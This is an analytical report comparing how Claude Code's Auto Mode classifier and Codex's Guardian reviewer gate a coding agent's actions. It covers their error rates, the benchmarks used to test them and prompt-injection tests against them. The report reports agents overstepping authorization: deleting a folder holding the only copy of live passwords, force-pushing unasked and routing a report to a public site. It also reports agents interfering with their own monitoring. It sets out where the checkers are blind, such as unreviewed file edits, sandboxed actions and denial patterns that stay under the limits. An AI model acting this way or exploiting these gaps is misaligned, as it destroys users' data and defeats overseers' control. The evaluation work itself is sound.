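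Because the classifier sees the agent's commands but not their results, it misses some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it on the cluster or made it up. It also can't learn that a repository is public from a command that looked this up. As a result, it will block some actions unnecessarily. When a command deletes a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and only an earlier result shows which folder that is, the classifier blocks the command until the user names the folder or the agent writes out the full path.

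Anthropic accepted this drawback in March and has since reduced it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes what it finds to the classifier. Organizations can also attach notes to an action's result for the classifier to read. This information comes from the program or the organization, not the agent, so the original reason for withholding explanations still holds.

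Since October, Anthropic's documentation has described this filtering only for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. It doesn't specify what the newer check on Anthropic's servers receives.

Unlike the classifier, the agent has to read files and web pages to do its work, so a separate check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans this content before the agent sees it. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning for the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

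The probe doesn't block anything, so the agent may still follow the planted instruction. If it does, the classifier judges the action it proposes without having seen that instruction. Anthropic argues that getting past both checks is much harder than getting past either one. This is plausible because the two checks look at different material, but only testing can establish how much harder it is.

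### What happens after a block

The agent normally keeps working after a block. Claude Code returns the refusal as the action's result and tells the agent to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer way instead of working around the block. If it was blocked from deleting the old branches, the agent might list the ones it considers abandoned and ask the user which to delete.

In one incident Anthropic described in August, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto Mode blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block of some kind, but this figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

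The explanation given for a blocked action has changed over time. In March, the agent received a reason with each refusal, and in June, according to Classmethod, Claude Code began showing reasons to the user as well. By September, most sessions gave only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Since October, the reason has usually been the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can look up the rule's full wording, and can approve an action from a list of recent blocks so that the agent may try it again.

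If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Auto Mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Any action the classifier allows resets the count of consecutive blocks. Approving the action in the prompt turns Auto Mode back on. The user can't change either limit. Anthropic describes the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Repeated blocks may also mean that the classifier knows too little about the organization's systems, and a person is well placed to tell which is the case.

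Scripted runs often have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By September, it refused the action and let the agent continue. This change lets a long job continue after a few false alarms, but it also means that an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions no longer has to stop.

According to Anthropic's error guide as of November 28, Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it, for example because the server takes too long. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code stops the agent's turn. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request and Claude Code can't shorten it, an interactive session shows the user a normal permission prompt.

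Anthropic tightened this further on November 6 for some users who had turned off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Until then, their sessions fell back on the built-in classifier when the server couldn't check an action. Now Claude Code asks the user or denies the action, unless the user has chosen to keep the older classifier.

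## How does Guardian decide whether an action may run?

Codex runs the agent's commands inside a sandbox. Guardian, a second model, mainly reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it doesn't review most actions. It bases its decision on how dangerous the action is and how clearly the user asked for it, and gives a reason.

### The sandbox comes first

The operating system enforces the sandbox. On a Mac, for example, it does this through Seatbelt. According to the *Sandbox* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, the same limits apply to the agent and to the tools it runs, such as git or a test runner. If a project's test tries to write to a folder outside the permitted area, the sandbox blocks the write.

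Codex has three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the default for local work, it can edit files only in the working folder and has no network access. The third, `danger-full-access`, removes these limits.

A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when the agent has to ask for approval. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to act outside it. Under `never`, Codex doesn't ask, so Guardian has nothing to review. Full Access, which many users chose to avoid approval prompts, combines `never` with `danger-full-access`, so it has neither the sandbox nor the reviewer.

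The `approvals_reviewer` setting determines who answers the requests. By default it is the user, and changing it to `auto_review` sends them to Guardian.

Some actions outside the sandbox don't need a review either, because users and administrators can write rules for commands that begin with particular words. In OpenAI's own settings, described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), one rule lets the agent list and view pull requests without approval. The settings also include a network policy that allows OpenAI's own sites, blocks pastebin.com (where anyone can post text publicly) and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses, so only those addresses produce a request for Guardian.

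### From request to decision

Suppose a Codex user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent needs to run a command that fetches an up-to-date list from the team's server. The sandbox blocks network access, so the agent requests permission to run the command outside it. Codex passes the request to the reviewer, a second Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If not, the first agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user.

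OpenAI lists five kinds of request that go to the reviewer:

- shell commands that need more access than the sandbox gives
- network requests that the sandbox or the network policy has blocked
- edits to files outside the permitted folders
- calls to apps and outside tools that require approval
- visits to a new website in the agent's browser

The labels attached to an outside tool can affect whether calls to it require approval, so a mislabeled tool might escape review. Permission prompts for Computer Use, which lets the agent operate other programs on the screen, still go to the user instead of Guardian.

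In the first version of Guardian, the reviewer gave each action a single risk score and approved only actions that scored below 80, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*, a note that accompanied the code in March 2026. By April, the reviewer was returning separate entries for risk, authorization, outcome and reason, according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex. In May, OpenAI said Guardian approves an action if it is low-risk, or if it is high-risk and the user has given enough authorization.

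It makes sense to judge an action's danger separately from whether the user has permitted it. Deleting a branch on a shared server is just as destructive when the user has specifically asked for it, but the user is then much more likely to want it. A single score combines danger and permission, so nobody reading it later can tell which one decided the case.

In the branch example, fetching the list is low-risk, so Guardian would presumably approve it. It would probably refuse the deletion because it is high-risk and the user's vague request doesn't clearly authorize it.

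OpenAI wants the reviewer to stop four kinds of harm: sending private data or passwords to untrusted destinations, searching for login details, weakening security broadly or permanently, and taking destructive actions that may be irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues add two more: running untrusted code, and following instructions in outside content that conflict with the user's.

In October, after two incidents in which OpenAI's own agents interfered with the monitoring of their behavior, the company said Auto-review now also detects and blocks attempts to disable such monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's staff must use Auto-review when they use Codex. It isn't clear whether customers get the same protection for their own monitoring systems.

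### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened record of the session. OpenAI says this record typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and relevant earlier actions and their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers.

Auto Mode's March design withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions from the classifier. In the branch example, if the list from the server shows that a colleague changed `login-test` yesterday, Guardian's reviewer can take that into account, while Auto Mode's classifier has only the command and the user's words.

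Guardian's reviewer can also look up missing information, though OpenAI says it rarely does. In the first version, the reviewer ran in a read-only sandbox and couldn't request more access, so any mistake it made while investigating could do little damage. The user's command rules didn't apply to it either, so a user who let the agent run every `python` command didn't give the reviewer the same permission.

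The disadvantage is that the extra material includes text the user didn't write, which may contain an instruction planted in a file or an agent's mistaken remark that the user has already agreed to something. Anthropic's filtering is meant to keep such text out, whereas OpenAI relies on the reviewer to recognize that it carries no authority.

### Ten thousand actions

In the illustrative batch of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, Guardian denied very few requests:

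| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| **Ran inside the sandbox without review** | 9,280 |
| **Went to Guardian** | 720 |
| Guardian approved | 713 |
| Guardian denied | 7 |
| Agent continued by a safer route after a denial | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user after a denial | 3 |

Guardian's approval rate is the share of reviewed actions that it let through:

713 ÷ 720 = 99.0%

Counting the actions that needed no review gives the share of all actions that went ahead:

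(9,280 + 713) ÷ 10,000 = 99.93%

Only 3 of the 720 requests interrupted the user, 240 times fewer than in manual mode. OpenAI estimates roughly 200 times fewer interruptions across its internal use in general.

The 99.93% figure is due more to the sandbox than to Guardian. If a stricter sandbox had produced four times as many requests (2,880) and Guardian had denied the same proportion, it would have denied 28 actions instead of 7, and the overall figure would have dropped to 99.72%. The user would have had to step in 12 times instead of 3. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the kind of work and on how the sandbox is set up.

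Neither percentage measures accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on both. The batch doesn't show whether the 7 denied actions were dangerous or the 713 approved ones were safe. Trębacz and colleagues separately tested Guardian's ability to catch dangerous actions.

Some of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox could also have done harm, since an agent can still ruin files in the folder it is allowed to edit.

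### After a denial

When Guardian refuses an action, Codex tells the agent why and instructs it not to seek the same result through a workaround or an indirect command. The agent may continue only if it has a substantially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, as it did in 4 of the 7 cases above.

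An agent that keeps retrying a denied action could eventually find a version that Guardian approves. According to OpenAI, Codex therefore stops the agent's current turn (its work since the user's last message) after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any result other than a denial resets the count of denials in a row.

The second limit catches agents that the first would miss. Suppose an agent gets two denials, then an approval, and repeats this pattern. It never reaches three denials in a row, but its tenth denial comes at the 14th review and ends the turn. An agent denied once in every six reviews would never reach either limit, because no stretch of 50 reviews would contain more than nine denials. Its denial rate would still be about 17 times the rate in OpenAI's batch, where Guardian denied roughly one request in a hundred.

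In the first version, Codex refused an action if the reviewer timed out, failed to start or returned a garbled answer. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without this distinction, a slow server could lead the agent to abandon a good approach.

Users who disagree with a denial can type `/approve` in the terminal version and pick the action from a list of up to ten recent ones. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, in the same context. If a user approves deleting `login-test`, the agent can't use that approval to delete `old-footer`.

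Guardian also reviews the retry, with a notice that the user has approved the action. It can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial, which is similar to Auto Mode's hard denies. This gives some protection to a user who picks the wrong entry from the list, but a user with a good reason to run the command may have to run it by hand.

### Who writes the policy

The reviewer's instructions are in the public Codex code. A company can replace the section about its own systems, for example to name its trusted servers. Individual users can write a policy in their own settings, but the company's version takes precedence.

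A replacement policy doesn't automatically keep the default wording, so OpenAI advises users to copy the whole default policy and then edit it. Someone who writes only a sentence about their own servers could lose useful instructions, as an Auto Mode user can by leaving out `"$defaults"`.

OpenAI also advises against using the policy to handle many routine requests. It suggests adjusting the sandbox instead, for instance by adding a scratch folder to the places the agent may edit, or by allowing `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. A rule that allows a command should name that specific command, not cover everything that begins with, say, `python`. Codex saves the reviewer's sessions by default, so users can check which requests come up most often before changing anything.

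OpenAI's documentation recommends giving the agent access to only a narrow set of additional folders, but the company's own configuration, published in May, opens the whole `~/development` folder. If that folder holds every project on a computer, an agent working on one project could edit all the others without a review. This is convenient for work that spans several projects, but it means the sandbox protects less against an agent that misunderstands its task.

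Administrators can set requirements that users can't override. OpenAI uses them to limit its staff to the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, so an employee who gets tired of approval requests can't switch to Full Access.

### Which model reviews now?

In the public Codex code, the reviewing model appears only as `codex-auto-review`, a label that doesn't show which model is used. The first version used GPT-5.4 if it was available and otherwise the same model as the agent. On April 16, OpenAI replaced the fixed model name with the label (Vaughan, 2026, *Purpose-Built Agent Models*), so it can now change the model on its servers without anyone having to update Codex.

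Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly. Two weeks earlier, Vaughan had prematurely taken the label as a sign that OpenAI was moving to a specialized and probably cheaper model. Trębacz and colleagues also found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, which is a reason not to choose a small model just to save money.

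OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. The Codex SDK guide *Models and Reasoning Configuration* covers models up to GPT-6.2 and still lists `codex-auto-review` as an internal model that users can't select. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer asked which model was behind the label and whether it could change. The only reply repeated the label.

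OpenAI probably no longer uses GPT-5.4 for this, but that can't be confirmed from the label. The test results that Trębacz and colleagues published in April may therefore be for a different reviewer from the one customers have now.

### Auto Mode and Guardian compared

| | Auto Mode | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a review** | Most shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools, with or without a sandbox | Requests to leave the sandbox, and uses of tools or websites that need approval |
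| **What the reviewer sees** | The user's messages and the agent's actions, without explanations or results (March design) | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions with their results |
| **Who sets the rules** | Anthropic, with additions from the organization and the developer | OpenAI, with a section that the organization or the user can replace |
| **What follows a block** | The agent looks for another way or asks the user. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, permission prompts return. | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the turn. |

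Auto Mode can catch more of the damage an agent does inside a project than Guardian can. A shell command that discards a day's unsaved changes would normally go to Auto Mode's classifier, but Guardian wouldn't review it if the sandbox permitted it. Auto Mode also works for people who have never set up a sandbox, and its classifier is harder to mislead with planted text because it doesn't receive the results of actions.

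Guardian's main advantage is that the sandbox firmly limits the actions Guardian doesn't review. If the agent misreads its task inside the sandbox, it can damage the project but can't send the code to a stranger. Guardian also makes fewer decisions and has more information for each one. But approved commands run outside the sandbox, where a mistake could do the most harm, so the safety of the 713 approved actions in OpenAI's batch depended on Guardian's judgment.

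OpenAI warns in its documentation that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and that mistakes are especially likely in unusual situations or when someone is trying to cause them. Trębacz and colleagues add that it isn't a defense against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Guardian wouldn't review it. They recommend also monitoring the agent in other ways, including by reading the hidden reasoning that Guardian doesn't receive.

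## How often do the checkers get ordinary cases wrong?

Most of the time, nobody is trying to mislead the checker. The agent is doing routine work, and the checker has to pick out the rare action that goes too far. The checker can fail by blocking a harmless action or by approving a dangerous one.

Judging a checker requires two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

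Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. Suppose a checker gives each action a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. Deleting a colleague's branch and deleting a temporary branch the agent made might both score 45, because the commands look almost the same. Lowering the limit to 40 would save the colleague's branch but also block the harmless deletion. To get both right, the checker has to give them different scores, which takes better judgment or more information.

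### Anthropic's three tests

In its March engineering post, Anthropic reported results on three sets of actions. The first, used to measure false alarms, contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' Claude Code sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic, often disguised attempts to leak data, such as sending sensitive files to a website or pushing code to an untrusted server.

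Anthropic measured the classifier's quick first stage alone, then together with the reasoned second stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned review cut false alarms by 95%, from about 850 to about 40. But it also let through roughly 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks that the quick stage had caught.

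Anthropic seems to have counted every block among the 10,000 real actions as a mistake. If a few of the blocked actions were dangerous, the true false-positive rate is slightly lower than 0.4%.

### When a vague request looks like consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then force-push, overwriting the branch's history on the server, even though the user said nothing about doing that.

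An earlier approval can cause the same mistake. If the user once let the agent delete a remote branch, the classifier may treat that as permission to delete a dozen more.

These errors are hard to remove because people rarely spell out everything they want. A classifier that allowed only what the user explicitly requested would block many actions the user clearly intended. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no fix "that doesn't cost more than it gains".

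By September, the rule on destructive git commands required users to name the target, which should prevent some of these misses. But when Anthropic announced in August that Auto Mode would become the default, it gave no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it's unclear how much better the classifier has become at catching them.

### What 52 cases can settle

A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about 9 misses. With so few cases, chance can change the rate a lot. Three fewer or three more misses would have made it 12% or 23%.

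The checker missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). Anthropic would need about 220 cases to reduce the margin to five percentage points either way. Such cases are scarce, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for how Anthropic found the cases. The set excludes any overeager action that no one noticed. If people tend to overlook the same actions the classifier misses, as testers did in Anthropic's later experiment, the true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

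Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's quick stage and to compare different designs. A held-out test set would have given a fairer estimate, though with only 52 cases, Anthropic had few to set aside.

The other two results are much more precise. The interval is about 0.3% to 0.5% for false alarms and about 4% to 7% for data leaks. So Anthropic knew fairly well how often its classifier interrupted its own staff, but only roughly how often the classifier missed the mistakes that Auto Mode is mainly meant to stop.

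### Why most blocks can be false alarms

The two error rates don't show how often a block is justified. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are dangerous. Anthropic's post doesn't give one, so suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. A checker with Auto Mode's March error rates would then produce roughly these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
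|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| **Total** | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 48 blocks, or one in six, stop a dangerous action. The checker allows 99.6% of harmless actions, but there are 999 of those for every dangerous one, so its 0.4% error rate produces more false alarms than catches. The miss rate is uncertain, but anywhere between 9% and 30%, the checker would stop 7 to 9 dangerous actions and the same 40 harmless ones.

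The quick stage alone would have stopped about 9 dangerous actions and 850 harmless ones. Catching one more dangerous action would have meant about 810 more false alarms, which is why Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate.

If 100 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the checker would block 83 of them and the same 40 or so harmless ones, so about two thirds of its blocks would be justified.

The missing base rate can't be estimated from published tests of coding agents, because researchers choose requests that are likely to cause trouble. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark drawn from documented incidents, agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 operations requests, most of which left something unclear, and turned off approval for individual actions. Of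 the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed at least one boundary, depending on the agent and model.

Even the wording of a request can change how often an agent oversteps. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran the same scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. (No checker was running, and the similarity to the checker's 17% miss rate is a coincidence.) In one scenario, the user asked for a folder to be tidied up, and Claude Code deleted everything in it, including some junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

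These figures are all shares of whole runs, and a run may contain many actions, so they would overstate the share of dangerous actions even if the requests were typical. But they show how much a checker's apparent reliability depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 20% of actions were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the checker in the example would stop 1,660 dangerous actions and 32 harmless ones, so 98% of its blocks would be justified.

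### Why false alarms can be worth it

A checker can save time overall even if most of its blocks are false alarms, because a false alarm often wastes little time. Anthropic says it leads to a single retry, in which the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. If each retry takes a minute, the 40 false alarms in the example waste 40 minutes. The 8 justified blocks make up for that if they save an average of five minutes each, and restoring a colleague's deleted branch could easily take longer than that.

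The checker also reduces the share of dangerous actions among those that run, from 10 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000.

This works only because the agent can continue after a block. In a session with 200 reviewed actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4% gives about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent of each other:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If each false alarm ended the session, long tasks would fail more often than not.

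Some false alarms have worse consequences than a retry. The agent may have no other way to do what the user wanted, and several blocks in a row bring back the permission prompts. Someone who reviews a list of blocked actions and finds that five out of six were harmless may also start approving them without reading, which is the problem Auto Mode was meant to solve.

### Why OpenAI's numbers can't be ranked against Anthropic's

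Trębacz and colleagues tested Guardian on real, user-approved requests to go beyond the sandbox, taken from a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex sessions in March 2026. Guardian approved 99.1% of them. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

Error rates calculated from these figures may not be comparable with Anthropic's. Guardian's false-positive rate would be 0.9%, against 0.4% for Auto Mode, and its miss rate would be 9.7%, against 17%, which would make Guardian seem stricter.

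However, the comparison reverses if you count false alarms across all of an agent's actions, not just the reviewed ones. In OpenAI's illustrative batch of 10,000 actions, only 720 went to Guardian, and a 0.9% false-alarm rate on those gives 6 or 7 false alarms. Auto Mode's figure is 40 in 10,000. So Guardian looks about twice as prone to false alarms per review, but about a sixth as prone per action. This is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 actions included the many that never reach the classifier.

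The two companies also defined a mistake differently. OpenAI's 99.1% measures agreement with users, who sometimes approve actions they shouldn't, so Guardian may have been right in some of the remaining 0.9% of cases.

The miss rates are also hard to compare. Anthropic's 17% comes from real cases, while OpenAI's 9.7% comes from synthetic ones, because its real traffic contained too few dangerous cases. Synthetic dangers may be easier to recognize. Auto Mode missed only 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic data leaks, though data leaks may also be easier to spot than other overeager actions. OpenAI hasn't said how many synthetic cases it used, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. Even if the cases had been identical, the two checkers could have the same true miss rate, because 9.7% falls within the 9% to 30% range for Auto Mode.

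Guardian's miss rate also leaves out anything that goes wrong inside the sandbox, such as a ruined file in the working folder, because Guardian doesn't review actions there.

A fair comparison would give both products the same tasks and count the interruptions and the harm that got through by any route. Neither company has published such a test for ordinary work.

### A test made of borderline cases

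Auto Mode did far worse in the first independent evaluation. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it in April on 128 requests, split equally among four kinds of operations work: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how explicit each request was, how many targets it covered and whether it involved a test or live system. Before testing, they specified which targets the user had authorized in each request.

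The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each one with the list of authorized targets, and a person who rechecked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44. The results depend heavily on whether the classifier reviewed the action:

| | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by the classifier** | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
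| **File edits that skipped the classifier** | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| **All actions** | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The overall miss rate of 81% is nearly five times Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable and attribute the gap to the choice of cases.

The test scenarios place authorized and forbidden targets close together by design. In one scenario, the user wants to cancel a job for ticket 4812. The agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. A command to cancel either one looks routine, and Auto Mode's classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier look-ups, which might show who owns each job.

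The same checker can score very differently on two sets of dangerous actions if one set has more borderline cases. Suppose it misses 5% of clearly dangerous actions and 70% of borderline ones. In a set of 82 clear cases and 18 borderline ones, it would miss about 4 of the clear cases and 13 of the borderline ones, or 17% in all. In a set with only borderline cases, it would miss 70%. These proportions are invented, but both published results could be accurate for the same reason.

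File edits account for the rest of the gap, because Auto Mode doesn't review edits in the agent's working folder. In this test, that folder contained files such as `jobs.json`, which recorded the state of the simulated systems. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited these files instead. Of the 78 misses in the tasks about deleting stored files, 49 happened this way.

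That part of the result depends on the simulation, because on most real systems, editing a local list of stored files wouldn't delete the files. But some teams keep the settings of live systems in project files. For them, the exemption for file edits is a gap, since a bad edit could do real damage once another program applies it.

Without the tasks about stored files, Auto Mode still missed 37 of 58 dangerous actions (64%). Anthropic uses old branches as an example of what Auto Mode blocks, but it missed 17 of 22 dangerous actions involving them. Some of these deleted local branches, which is less serious than deleting branches on a shared server.

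The classifier seemed to react more to how much a command appeared to affect than to who owned the target. It was less likely to stop a command that named one branch than one that deleted several at once. Vaguer wording made no consistent difference. This suggests that the classifier mainly struggled to tell similar targets apart, which it can't do reliably from the command and the user's words alone.

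The classifier was stricter on live systems than on test systems, but not much better at telling good actions from bad ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% on test systems to 74.7% on live ones, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Auto Mode slightly raised the overall share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% when nothing checked its actions to 32.8%. The share rose for only one kind of task, restarting services, where it went from 43.8% to 59.4%.

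More than half of the actions in this test were dangerous, so the 81% figure doesn't predict how the classifier would do in ordinary programming. It is more relevant to someone who gives an agent loosely worded requests on systems that hold both their own resources and other people's. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and many of its rules since April, so a rerun might give different results.

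### Commands that hide what they do

In the stress test, the classifier could determine what each command would do, but not whether it had the right target. Some other commands don't show even what they will do. For example, `make clean && make` usually deletes the files from an earlier build and rebuilds the program. But a file called the Makefile determines what gets deleted, and in a badly written project that could include the source code.

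In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in a twin is always a false alarm.

Auto Mode blocked the harmful command in four of the dangerous tasks (3.9%) and the harmless command in four of the twins (also 3.9%), so a block was no evidence that the tool was harmful. The damage occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with Auto Mode, compared with 71.6% when another setup ran the same agent without approval. With only 102 tasks, chance could explain that difference.

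Auto Mode's rules about consent don't help here, because the user asked for the exact command that does the damage. In one task, the user requested a database migration with `make migrate`, and the command also deleted three tables. Anthropic says the classifier examines a script that the agent writes and then runs, because the script's text appears in the agent's actions. But the tools in this test were already in the project, so their contents would appear only in the results of the agent's actions, which the classifier doesn't see under Auto Mode's March design.

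Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program with its own rules, but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier's model instead of one of Anthropic's. Another model might have blocked more or fewer commands. But it's hard to see how any model could have reliably told the twins apart when it received the same request and command in both.

On SABER, another research team's benchmark, tasks ended in harm 14.8% of the time with Auto Mode and 19.7% without an approval step. But the agent completed fewer tasks safely with Auto Mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4%. SABER only partly tests ordinary work, because 275 of its 682 tasks contain planted instructions. The runs without an approval step also used a different program to operate the agent, which could explain some of the difference.

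Wu and colleagues left Guardian out because most of the harm in their tasks would have happened inside its default sandbox, where Guardian would not have reviewed it. Ji and colleagues also tested only Auto Mode. The only published error rates for Guardian on overeager actions therefore come from OpenAI.

### Lowering both error rates at once

Wu and colleagues built a checker, Caper, that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to allow it. A second model receives a short report of what the command changed, and Caper restores the earlier state if that model rejects the command. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report, the same checker caught many of the harmful commands but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because it had no good way to tell the two apart.

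The same researchers designed Caper and the test with the safe twins, so the test probably suits Caper well. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message to an outside server, so it has to cut off the network while it tries out a command. Still, the comparison with and without the report shows that better information can reduce false alarms without making a checker more lenient. Anthropic's check for unsaved work before destructive commands applies this idea on a small scale.

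Clearer rules can have a similar effect. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested small, fast models that estimate how likely an action is to break each of a list of rules. With a one-sentence definition for each of 23 rules, the eight best models gave false alarms on only 1.2% to 2.7% of individual rule checks. But each action went through all 23 checks, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the agent, so these models interrupted 12% to 32% of the harmless actions.

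Beno then added examples of what each rule covered and what it didn't. One model, Jev 1.14, had missed 10.7% of the hazards and interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions. With the examples, it missed 1.8% and interrupted 12. It also improved on both measures in a set of scenarios written later.

Beno's cases were synthetic, and the company behind the study, Agent Approve, is building a product of this kind. The study didn't test Auto Mode or Guardian. Its largest gains came from expanding one-sentence rules, but Anthropic's classifier already had detailed instructions in March, and rewording them then didn't fix its errors about consent.

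## What have tests with hostile instructions and simulated attacks shown?

Most of the error rates so far come from agents that were trying to help. In August 2026, Anthropic published results from two outside companies that tested Auto Mode against attacks. Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in the material the agent read, and none of its attacks succeeded against Claude models in Auto Mode. Apollo Research inserted simulated attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

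In the October study, more than half of the attacks got through. These results can all be correct, because the share of attacks that get through depends on the attacker as much as on the checker.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, which used the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of July 17. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each with every model, for a total of 720 attempts per model.

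An attack counted as a success if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for login details.

With Auto Mode on, none of the 720 attempts worked against any of the three Claude models in the test (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% worked. Trajectory Labs also ran the scenarios without a checker, using the Claude Code mode that bypasses permissions and Codex's Full Access mode:

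| | Attacks that succeeded without a checker | Attacks that succeeded with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Three Claude models** | 0.09% (2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

Anthropic published the percentages. The counts follow from them, if the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models.

### How much of this was the checker?

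A planted instruction does damage only if the agent follows it and the checker then allows the resulting action. The runs without a checker show how often the agent follows the instruction.

Claude did so in only about 2 of 2,160 attempts, so Auto Mode had almost nothing to stop. If the attempts are independent, a second run without any checker would also have had about a 14% chance of no successful attacks. The drop from 2 to 0 could therefore be luck, and the perfect score is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

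Codex's protections had more attacks to stop. With them on, successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 137 to 42, a 69% drop. The sandbox may account for some of that drop, because the Full Access mode used for comparison removes both the sandbox and the reviewer.

Anthropic notes that GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review still did worse than Claude with no checker. That is good evidence that Claude resists prompt injection, but little evidence of which company has the better checker.

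Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has better evidence about Auto Mode itself, because it includes models that often fell for the attacks. Anthropic tested them on 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

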